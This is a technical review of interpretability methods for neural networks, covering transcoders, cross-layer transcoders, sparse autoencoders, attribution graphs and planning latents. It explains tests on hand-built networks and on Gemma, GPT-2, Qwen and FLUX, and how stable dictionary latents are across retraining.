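Suppose the second "Aunt" activates an "Aunt" latent with strength 2, and "Sally" activates a "follows Aunt" latent with strength 3. If the last factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. This would explain the attention pattern in terms of latents, but it involves many pairs. With about 100 active latents at each position, a single score for one head depends on about 10,000 pairs. Several heads may also act together, in which case the explanation for any one of them could be misleading.

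### Planning in models of different sizes

Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of planning when the model Haiku wrote poetry. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", latents for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". They found such latents in about half of the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for similar mechanisms in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using one transcoder per MLP layer. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation causes it both to produce the word later and to write something beforehand that prepares for the word.

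The simplest task uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In the largest model's graph, latents for "accountant" activate latents that promote "an".

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen ablated the planning latents when a model was right and multiplied them by five when it was wrong. Ablation made "an" less likely, and amplification made it much more likely. Amplifying random latents didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect when the correct word was "a", which the models tend to predict anyway.

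Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the direction for "accountant" overlaps with the direction for "an" and promotes it directly. They changed the planning latents while holding all other latents at their original values. The effects became much weaker, and amplification now did harm as often as it helped, so much of the effect passes through other latents, as the graph predicts. This is a better test of a circuit than changing a latent and observing the output, because it blocks the proposed intermediate step. But they changed all of an example's planning latents together, so the result supports the sequence of steps more than the division into latents.

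The same approach gave a mostly negative result on rhyming couplets. The largest models had latents for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed these and injected the latents for another rhyme, the models used the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. Normally, they rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. The latents therefore help determine the final word, which meets the first condition.

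For the second condition, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without the injected rhyme and had the steered model complete both. It ended both kinds of line with the new rhyme about equally often, so the lines written with the injected rhyme led up to it no better than the original lines did. In a minority of couplets, the largest models seemed to plan short phrases, such as "in the night".

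These graphs also used frozen attention, so the researchers ran separate interventions to learn how the rhyme reaches the second line. The interventions showed that latents for the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the end of the first line.

### An image model with 32 MLPs replaced

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1 schnell, which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. Its early blocks process the prompt and the picture with separate MLPs, and the two exchange information only through attention. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each MLP in the first 16 blocks, and left the other 41 blocks unchanged.

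The researchers then generated pictures from 512 prompts with all 32 transcoders in place and no error terms. The model's final internal representation of each picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original's. The pictures kept their overall composition and style but differed in fine detail. When the researchers added error terms and froze attention at a single step, the similarity rose to between 0.985 and 1.000, with only rounding causing the remaining differences. This shows that they built the local model correctly. The 0.784 reflects how well the transcoders replace the MLPs, but it is hard to judge without a comparison, such as the score for replacing the same MLPs with their average outputs.

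The graphs also had large gaps. For latents that respond to the picture, other latents accounted for 46% of the input-dependent part of their activation in a pruned graph, and error nodes accounted for 30%. For latents that respond to the prompt, other latents accounted for 84%.

One experiment tests whether the graph helps choose which latents to change. FLUX tends to draw some objects in red even when the prompt asks for another colour, as in "a white stop sign". Mazur and colleagues suppressed a latent for red together with three others, and compared methods of choosing those three. An annotator judged 240 pictures for each method without knowing which method had produced them.

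| Latents suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red latent only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus three that are often active with the red latent | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

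The graph gave the best result, but its lead of 5.4 percentage points over latents that are often active together was not statistically significant. It also destroyed significantly fewer objects, by 7.9 points, but this difference shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant when an AI model judged the same pictures. On this task, tracing the connections between latents was only slightly more useful than counting how often they fire together.

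## Tests on networks whose mechanism is already known

Nobody fully knows how a model such as Gemma or Claude works inside, so researchers can check a proposed circuit only by testing its predictions. In some smaller networks, they can compare the latents directly with the known mechanism, because they set the weights by hand or trained the network so that its units are easy to identify. A failure in such a network shows that a method can go wrong, and often why, but not how often it goes wrong in a large model.

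The correct answer in these tests has to describe the network, not just its training data. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a known four-state process. When the states were easy to infer, the process's transition probabilities could be recovered almost as well from an untrained transformer as from a trained one, and adding a small SAE did not help.

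### A latent for something the layer never learned

Olah uses a layer that replaces every number in its input with the number's absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.5, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. Olah trained transcoders on inputs in which each number was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoders learned almost exactly one latent per neuron in the layer.

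Olah then repeated one input, p, in the training data, where p has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that fires on p and outputs p. The layer has no such mechanism, since it handles p as it handles any other input. The latent would be correct for a model that had memorised p, but here only the transcoder had memorised it.

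The sparsity penalty favors the invented latent. The layer's own mechanism needs three active latents on p, one for each nonzero number, while the invented latent produces the same output alone. With decoder directions of length one, total activation falls from 3 to √3, or about 1.73. Olah used a penalty closer to a fixed amount per active latent, which favors the invented latent even more. The latents for the three separate numbers also shifted so that they no longer fired on p. Olah found that the product of repetition and the sparsity penalty determined whether invented latents formed, and both are necessary.

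The error appears on inputs close to p. Suppose the invented latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three positions. On p it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the layer gives (1.1, 1, 1), but this latent on its own gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

### Matching the layer's response to small changes

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The layer's Jacobian on p for the first three numbers has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The Jacobian of the example's invented latent has 1s in all nine places.

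In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term per active neuron, which multiplies the neuron's output weights by its input weights. It therefore reflects the layer's weights as well as its outputs. Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's loss for any difference between the two tables:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Building these tables for a large layer would take a great deal of computation. Olah instead multiplies both tables by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

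In the absolute-value network, this removed the invented latent, though the latents for the three numbers stayed slightly misaligned. A transcoder could also exploit a penalty on total activation by learning latents with large weights and very negative offsets. Their steep slopes help to match the Jacobian, but they are barely active, so they add little to the penalty. A fixed penalty on each active latent, regardless of how strongly it activates, reduces the benefit of this solution.

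Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model. Suppose one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. The Jacobian should then contain one strong response from the feature and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that copied all ten would reproduce side effects of superposition. This reasoning depends on superposition being the right account of the model. If later layers use the weak responses, leaving them out would hide part of the mechanism.

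Measurements on language models show a large mismatch. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared Jacobians in the 18-layer research model described earlier and found that agreement seemed to worsen as transcoders grew. They point out that each active latent responds to only one input direction, so a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond to at most 50 directions at a time. Replacing the latents with sparsely active linear transformations, each of which can respond to many directions, gave substantially better agreement at the same L0.

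*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between a transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's in Gemma 3 4B. Some of the gap could be the harmless clutter Olah describes, but nobody has measured how much. Until someone does, a transcoder's low error on ordinary text is weak evidence about how the layer would respond to changes in its input.

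### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

The absolute-value network has one layer, so it cannot show whether a dictionary preserves the order of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a two-layer network with weights set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. Four neurons in layer 0 compare the inputs:

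e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One neuron in layer 1 combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, both pairs differ, so e and h are 1 while f and g are 0. The last neuron gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means true. If d changes to −1, h falls to 0 and the last neuron gives 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly but used only eight latents, all in layer 0. Four each detect one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and set the matching intermediate values to zero.

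On the input above, a single latent fires and writes e, h and i. A circuit built from this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer directly, with e and h as by-products, whereas in the real network e and h produce the answer. If a researcher sets e to 0 between the layers, the real network's answer changes from 1 to 0, but the CLT's answer stays at 1 because it has no active latent that reads the input to layer 1. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their layer-1 latents read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

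The CLT skips the step because its sparsity penalty rises only slightly when an active latent writes to another layer. The penalty depends on the joint length of a latent's decoder directions, meaning their length when joined into one vector. A latent that writes 1 to each of e, h and i has a joint length of √3, or 1.73. Using one latent for e and h and another for i would total √2 + 1, or 2.41. Including the final answer in an already active latent therefore adds 0.32, compared with 1 for a new latent. The difference grows with depth, since 25 decoder directions of length one have a joint length of 5. A Top-k CLT limits only how many latents are active, so the extra directions don't count toward its limit.

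One possible fix is to penalize each layer's decoder direction separately. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers, so the lower penalty for writing to several layers may not be the main cause in those models. Another possible fix is to let latents write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but not the shorter ones.

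### Whether a skipped step matters

A second reader said that a circuit's unfaithfulness matters only when it makes the circuit mispredict the model's behavior on new inputs, and asked for an input outside the original 16 on which the CLT and the network give different outputs.

A simplified lookup table with four latents shows how that can happen. One latent computes ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), and the other three use the sign patterns for the remaining true combinations. Together they give the right final answer on all 16 inputs. But for a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and i = 1, while all four latents give 0.

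The authors agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data, but they did not think this was enough. Two programs can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly and still work differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. The reader replied that the definition of faithfulness mattered less than whether circuits make wrong predictions.

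Much of this disagreement disappears if the predictions include the effects of interventions. The two multiplication programs would respond differently if someone changed a number halfway through the calculation. An auditor predicting what will happen after a developer edits a model therefore needs to know which computation the model performs. For the same reason, the CLT's lookup table would be a poor account of the XOR network even if it gave the same output on every possible input.

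### Signs of skipped steps in language models

The same study looks for signs of this problem in real models, whose mechanism is unknown. In GPT-2 small, a CLT had more than three times as many active latents in layer 0 as in many later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained jointly in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers traced what contributed to the model's top prediction on a mix of memorised, handwritten and ordinary texts. The contributions built up steadily across the layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of them came from the first two layers with a CLT. Different teams trained the two Gemma dictionaries, so their architecture may not explain the whole difference.

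A shift toward early layers could also mean that a CLT is working as intended. Its purpose is to replace repeated copies of a latent, such as the chain of Copenhagen latents described earlier, with a single early one. The study proposes distinguishing the two cases by breaking the connection between layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only reinforces a feature, but fail if that layer transforms an intermediate result into something new.

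In another preliminary result, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents in two open CLTs wrote less to later layers when their encoder directions resembled a neuron's (correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models). They think the connections to later layers may therefore be unfaithful. However, a feature that several layers compute together would also write to many layers and might not resemble any one neuron, so the result fits both explanations.

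An example from the MIT software licence shows how much the choice of dictionary can affect the explanation. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of latents appear to combine to produce this answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model uses general grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

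The CLT has no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. Its circuit runs mainly from latents in the first two layers that identify tokens or fire on everything, which suggests that the model simply memorised the licence.

The researchers tested the verb latents on other texts. The latents fired at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These effects on other texts count against an explanation based only on memorisation. But steering can work through a direction the model does not normally use for the task. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right in this case and that the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

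### A language model with known sparse units

Hand-built networks don't process language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and designed its MLP layers so that the units would be known. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but on each token all except the eight most active are set to zero. The layer's output is therefore the sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

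These neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. An AI judge wrote descriptions of 100 of them and used them to predict which texts activated each neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. One neuron fires on text about loud noises, and another on the lesson at the end of a story. On 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough to keep at least 95% of the probability of the model's chosen word, and the median circuit size was 12.

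The researchers then trained an SAE on the middle layer's MLP output and a transcoder on the same layer. Each had 8,192 latents with eight active at once, the same as the layer. For each true neuron, they found the latent with the most similar direction, then averaged the cosine similarities.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Average cosine with the neurons' true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
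| The same cosine across all five sparsity settings | 0.559 to 0.720 | 0.365 to 0.469 |

The transcoder had 3.8 times less error, and its alignment was 52.6% better. It also did better in every other setting, with different numbers of active latents and types of sparsity.

The absolute similarities are less encouraging. A cosine of 0.709 means that about half of a true vector's squared length lies along the closest latent. For the SAE's 0.465, the share is about 22%. By chance, the best of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.24 with a given vector. The averages could also combine good and bad matches. On the input side, the transcoder's average cosine with the true vectors was lower, at 0.564.

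The SAE's result is especially informative because the test suited it. The true vectors formed a valid sparse dictionary of exactly the right size, which the SAE could have learned. Instead, it found other directions that reconstructed 96% of the squared variation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports limitations of SAEs in idealised settings.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to its objective, which requires it to reproduce the layer's output from the layer's input. The transcoder's architecture may also help, because both it and the layer multiply the input by a matrix and keep a few large values. The alternative settings change only the details of that selection. An ordinary MLP keeps many more neurons active, so the transcoder's advantage might be smaller on one.

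Networks other than sparse dictionaries can also fail to recover a layer's units. Shabalin and Piotrowski took an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B with 10,240 neurons and trained a new MLP of the same design and width to reproduce its outputs. The copy left only 2.3% of the variation unexplained, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a counterpart whose input and output directions both matched with a cosine above 0.7. In a copy half as wide, the share fell to 28.2%. Part of the problem is therefore that a layer's outputs do not fully reveal how it produced them.

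The Sparse Transformer is also a limited test of SAEs because its units are neurons by design, whereas SAEs are used on the assumption that ordinary models store features across many neurons. Korznikov and colleagues came closer to that situation by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer's 8,192. About 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of each new neuron's associations, while each original neuron was linked mainly to about 20 new ones. One new neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Compression thus produced the kind of polysemantic neurons that superposition predicts, in a network whose original features are known. Training an SAE on the compressed layer would be a fairer test of whether SAEs can recover those features.

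### Comparing latents with a circuit found earlier

GPT-2 small is an ordinary language model, but researchers had already worked out much of how it names the recipient in the sentences about Mary and John described above. The signal for which name to ignore carries both the repeated name and its position. Researchers inferred this circuit from interventions, so it is less certain than a mechanism that someone built by hand.

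In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used the circuit to judge SAEs. They described each prompt by the correct name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. For each value of these three properties, they calculated a vector by averaging the activations on prompts with that value and subtracting the average over all prompts. If the overall average were (2, 1) and the average when the correct name is Mary were (3, 1), the vector for Mary as the correct name would be (1, 0). An activation is then roughly the overall average plus the vectors for its prompt's three values.

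Researchers compare SAEs against this supervised dictionary. To change the answer from Mary to John, a researcher subtracts the Mary vector and adds the John vector. The edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same word as it does with activations patched in from a real prompt about John. To keep the comparison fair, researchers could remove one latent and add one in the main SAE test.

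They also measured how much of the activation each edit removed. Without this check, an SAE with one latent for every combination of the three properties could pass by swapping one whole combination for another, the same shortcut as the CLT's lookup table. Passing that way would not show that the SAE had separated the properties.

The results depended heavily on the SAE's design and training data. Standard SAEs trained on prompts from the task preserved the behaviour well when their reconstructions replaced the activations, but they were much worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Top-k SAEs and gated SAEs, another newer design, came close to the supervised dictionary. They did best when the researchers chose whichever latents worked, regardless of what they seemed to represent. An SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse, so training had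 found something useful.

Standard SAEs trained on general web text did poorly on both tests. In a separate experiment on a small model trained on children's stories, Top-k SAEs trained on general story text also did worse than the supervised vectors, even when the researchers changed up to eight latents. The best results therefore come from SAEs trained on a narrow task that researchers already understood, an easier situation than auditors usually face.

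The known circuit also helped Makelov and colleagues find features that the SAEs missed. In one attention head, the correct name and the repeated name affect the model's answer about equally. Across a wide range of training settings, SAEs found a reasonably good latent for up to 85% of the correct names, but for at most 10% of the repeated ones. The vectors for the correct names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. Reconstructing a long vector reduces an SAE's reconstruction error more than reconstructing a short one, even if the model relies equally on both.

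The ten or more latents mentioned earlier for the order of the two names came from the same head. The researchers found that these latents were more similar across random seeds and training datasets than expected by chance, so overfitting does not fully explain them. They then reproduced the splitting with artificial activations drawn from two overlapping groups. An SAE with many randomly placed latents could reach a lower loss than one with a single latent for each group, regardless of the strength of the sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data.

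## Retrained, resized and randomised dictionaries

Researchers have no list of an ordinary language model's true units to compare latents with, but they can keep the model fixed and change the dictionary. If latents are the model's own units, a larger dictionary or one trained from a new random seed should contain the same latents, and a dictionary of random directions should do clearly worse.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

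Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They compared the SAEs by "stitching", which means inserting a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error.

Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the smaller dictionary has a single latent with the direction (1, 0). It reconstructs (2, 0), leaving a squared error of 1. Inserting a latent with the direction (0, 1) adds the missing information, so the reconstruction becomes (2, 1) and the error falls to 0. If we instead insert a second latent with the direction (1, 0), the reconstruction becomes (4, 0) and the error rises to 5, because both latents reconstruct the same component. A latent like this has to replace the existing one.

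Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary, meaning that no latent there had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to theirs. Inserting such latents into the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure". The smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 on inputs where this latent was inactive to 3.29 on inputs where it was active, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

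Missing latents make the smaller dictionary incomplete, but the latents it has could still be units. A harder problem is that some latents in the larger dictionary closely resemble several in the smaller one, which suggests that the larger dictionary has combined them. If so, enlarging a dictionary changes its existing units as well as adding new ones.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

To test whether latents break down into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the first one's decoder directions instead of the language model's activations. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 directions, the meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

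A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test of such decompositions, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so the larger dictionary's latents look partly like combinations of a smaller dictionary's latents.

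However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest of the Einstein direction might be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model could also use "Einstein" as a unit in some circuits, as with the elephant direction in Bushnaq's example. Shi and colleagues point out that decomposing decoder directions does not test the model's activations or the effects of interventions.

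The researchers tried an informal intervention on three cities in GPT-2. They replaced some of the meta-latents for Tokyo with ones for Paris, which changed Tokyo's language to French and its currency to the euro without changing its country or continent. This suggests that the parts of a city latent can have separate effects. But they found the successful edits by trying every combination, and they could not change some combinations of attributes. One meta-latent that helped change Tokyo's country to France seemed to represent words ending in "-us", which is hard to reconcile with that effect.

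In an informal account of the work, the researchers compared latents and meta-latents to organisms and cells, which are both useful levels of description. The comparison is a good reason to keep dictionaries of several sizes, but it doesn't show that the model computes at all of those levels. Accepting it also means giving up the claim that any one dictionary contains the units.

### Splitting and absorption

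Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues saw in their base64 latents, continues in larger dictionaries. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 24,576 latents, one latent fires on the word "talk". In a dictionary twice as large, seven narrower latents replace it. The model might use "talk" in seven ways, but splitting can also come from the SAE's training alone, as it did in the artificial data with only two groups. Dictionaries may differ from other methods in this respect. Shi and colleagues report that one method of splitting up a model's weights kept about the same number of active components when researchers allowed it to use more.

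Absorption is a different fault, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific latent also represents the general feature. Suppose a model has a feature for "starts with S" in the direction (1, 0) and another for the word "short" in the direction (0, 1). The activation is (1, 0) on "sun" and (1, 1) on "short". If a dictionary has one latent for each feature, two latents must be active on "short".

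An SAE can represent "short" with one active latent if the "short" latent's decoder points along (1, 1) and the S latent's encoder is (1, −1). The S latent is then 1 on "sun" but ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 on "short". This dictionary and the original both reconstruct the two words perfectly, but with decoder directions of length one, this one reduces total activation on "short" from 2 to 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours an S latent that is inactive on "short", and a list of the texts that activate it most would not show this exception.

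Shi and colleagues describe a case like this that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detects words beginning with S fairly well but doesn't activate on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. Chanin and colleagues measured the model's preference for the correct first letter over incorrect ones. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this preference by more than 6 logits, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent. The model was therefore using that direction on "short" even though the S latent was inactive.

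This is strong evidence against treating a single latent as a unit. Its general importance is less clear. Average absorption rates reached about 35% in a wider set of dictionaries and rose with dictionary size and sparsity, but they depend on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand. The tests on trained models also cover only first-letter spelling.

Smaller dictionaries don't solve the problem, because they tend to merge features that often occur together. In SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and labels for every design but worsened absorption for all but one. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, whose first latents have to reconstruct activations on their own. This helps general latents stay general, but Shi and colleagues note that it imposes a hierarchy in advance and doesn't show that the model uses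 one.

### The latents that account for most of the activation

Splitting and absorption concern particular latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ask what a whole dictionary should look like if people are to use its latents as basic units of explanation. They argue that it should:

- give each latent one meaning;
- give each concept one latent;
- cover all the concepts;
- contain no latents that never fire;
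- activate only a few latents on each input.

They describe these conditions as necessary but not sufficient for causal uses, which also depend on what later layers do with the latents.

Their main contribution is to weight latents by dominance, which is a latent's share of the total activation on an input. If three latents have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. Across hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, each SAE's ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and more than 30% in some SAEs.

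The dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to have near-duplicates. A simple average of interpretability over the dictionary hides their lower scores. If 990 latents score 0.9 and ten score 0.5, the simple average is 0.896, but if those ten supply 30% of the activation, the activation-weighted average is 0.78.

Making an SAE sparser may not separate features better. Zhang and Wang ask whether it mainly suppresses weak latents and concentrates activity in a few strong ones. In GPT-2 small, sparser dictionaries had more dominant latents in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. However, dominance only measures activation. A latent can activate strongly on every input without affecting later layers, so weighting latents by dominance does not show which ones the model depends on.

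### Retraining with another random seed

An SAE's training starts from random weights set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

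Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same model and data with different random seeds, and the two shared only 42% of their latents. Two larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a universal list of the features a model uses.

Later studies compared more runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of several sparsity levels on Pythia-70M. The table lists these results alongside a comparison of same-size SAEs from the stitching study. The percentages come from different tests, so they do not estimate a single rate.

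| Study | Dictionary | Latents found again |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, with a sparsity penalty | 94% in one other run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents, Top-k | 42% in one other run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | 30% in one other run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 16,384 latents, 64 active | 52% in at least 95% of other runs |
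| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents, 64 active | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | The same, 128 active | 56% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | The same, 256 active | 3% in both other runs |

The last figure is an extreme case. Pythia-70M's residual stream has only 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents is hardly a sparse description. Only 21% of the latents fired often enough to count as live, and even among the live latents, only about 16% were stable.

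Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. But longer training does not remove all the differences between dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an older ReLU design with about 62 active latents had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations. A Top-k SAE with 64 active latents explained 89%, but only 52% of its latents were stable and 10% were unstable. JumpReLU fell between them on stability and explained 88%. Some of the instability may therefore come from latents that the newer designs add to reconstruct the activations more closely.

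The unstable latents matter less to the model's output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of stable latents and sets of unstable ones, making the unstable sets four times as large because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The labels for unstable latents also tended to describe surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable latents.

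Stable latents seem to match in when they fire as well as in direction. Lim and colleagues found that matched latents in different runs fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. Latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were also more likely to recur. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place the directions. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every SAE has to devote latents to.

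Stability is still only a necessary condition. In the drawing model, every retrained dictionary might find the giraffe latent.

### A common pool of features or different axes

One reply to these results is that every SAE samples from the same large pool of features, so two dictionaries would differ even if every latent in both were real. Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents give this some support, because many are easy to label. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1, but the nearest latent in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

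In the nine-seed experiment, about 35% of latents were absent from all eight other dictionaries. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each other SAE, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be absent from all eight. If SAEs draw their latents from a shared pool of features, that pool would have to contain some features that nearly every SAE learns and a very long tail that few SAEs learn.

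Gerasimov and colleagues offer another explanation for many unstable latents. Different SAEs may find the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes, just as the grid on a map can be drawn at different angles. The unstable latents in one run occupied a smaller set of directions than the stable ones, and that set largely reappeared in other runs even though the individual latents did not.

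They tested this idea on artificial activations with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 generic features almost every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features less well.

The test shows that latents can be unstable even when there are true features, since the 20 features in the plane were as real as the other 80. But a latent from such a region may be one of many equally convenient axes, and the dictionary doesn't show which of them, if any, the model uses. Lim and colleagues argue that this can't explain their stable latents, since different axes in the same region would not fire on the same tokens.

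If runs find different parts of a common pool, combining their latents should help. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with those that recurred most. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE and had more stable latents. However, the training also made some latents less stable, which suggests that less reproducible directions are useful for reconstruction. Researchers can reduce seed dependence with little loss of reconstruction accuracy, but they still need interventions to find out whether the resulting latents are units of the model's computation.

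### What the dictionary leaves out

Retraining tests the latents in a dictionary, but how well the dictionary explains the model also depends on what it leaves out. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million latents. They reported that each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

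Shi and colleagues describe a study by Engels and colleagues of how this remainder changes with dictionary size. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of the variance roughly followed

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 25% for 131,072. On this formula, no dictionary would leave less than 18.6% unexplained, though that limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested. Rare features could be missing from the dictionaries, or part of the activation might not be sparse at all, in which case a larger sparse dictionary would not capture it.

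A linear function of the original activation can predict much of a dictionary's error. Engels and colleagues report scores from 0.15 to 0.72 for predicting the error vector and from 0.70 to 0.95 for its squared length, where 1 means perfect prediction. Larger dictionaries also performed poorly on many of the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding latents does not simply remove errors at random.

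Enlarging the dictionary while holding the number of active latents fixed reduced the predictable part of the error but left the rest roughly constant. Both parts, including the one that larger dictionaries did not reduce, worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

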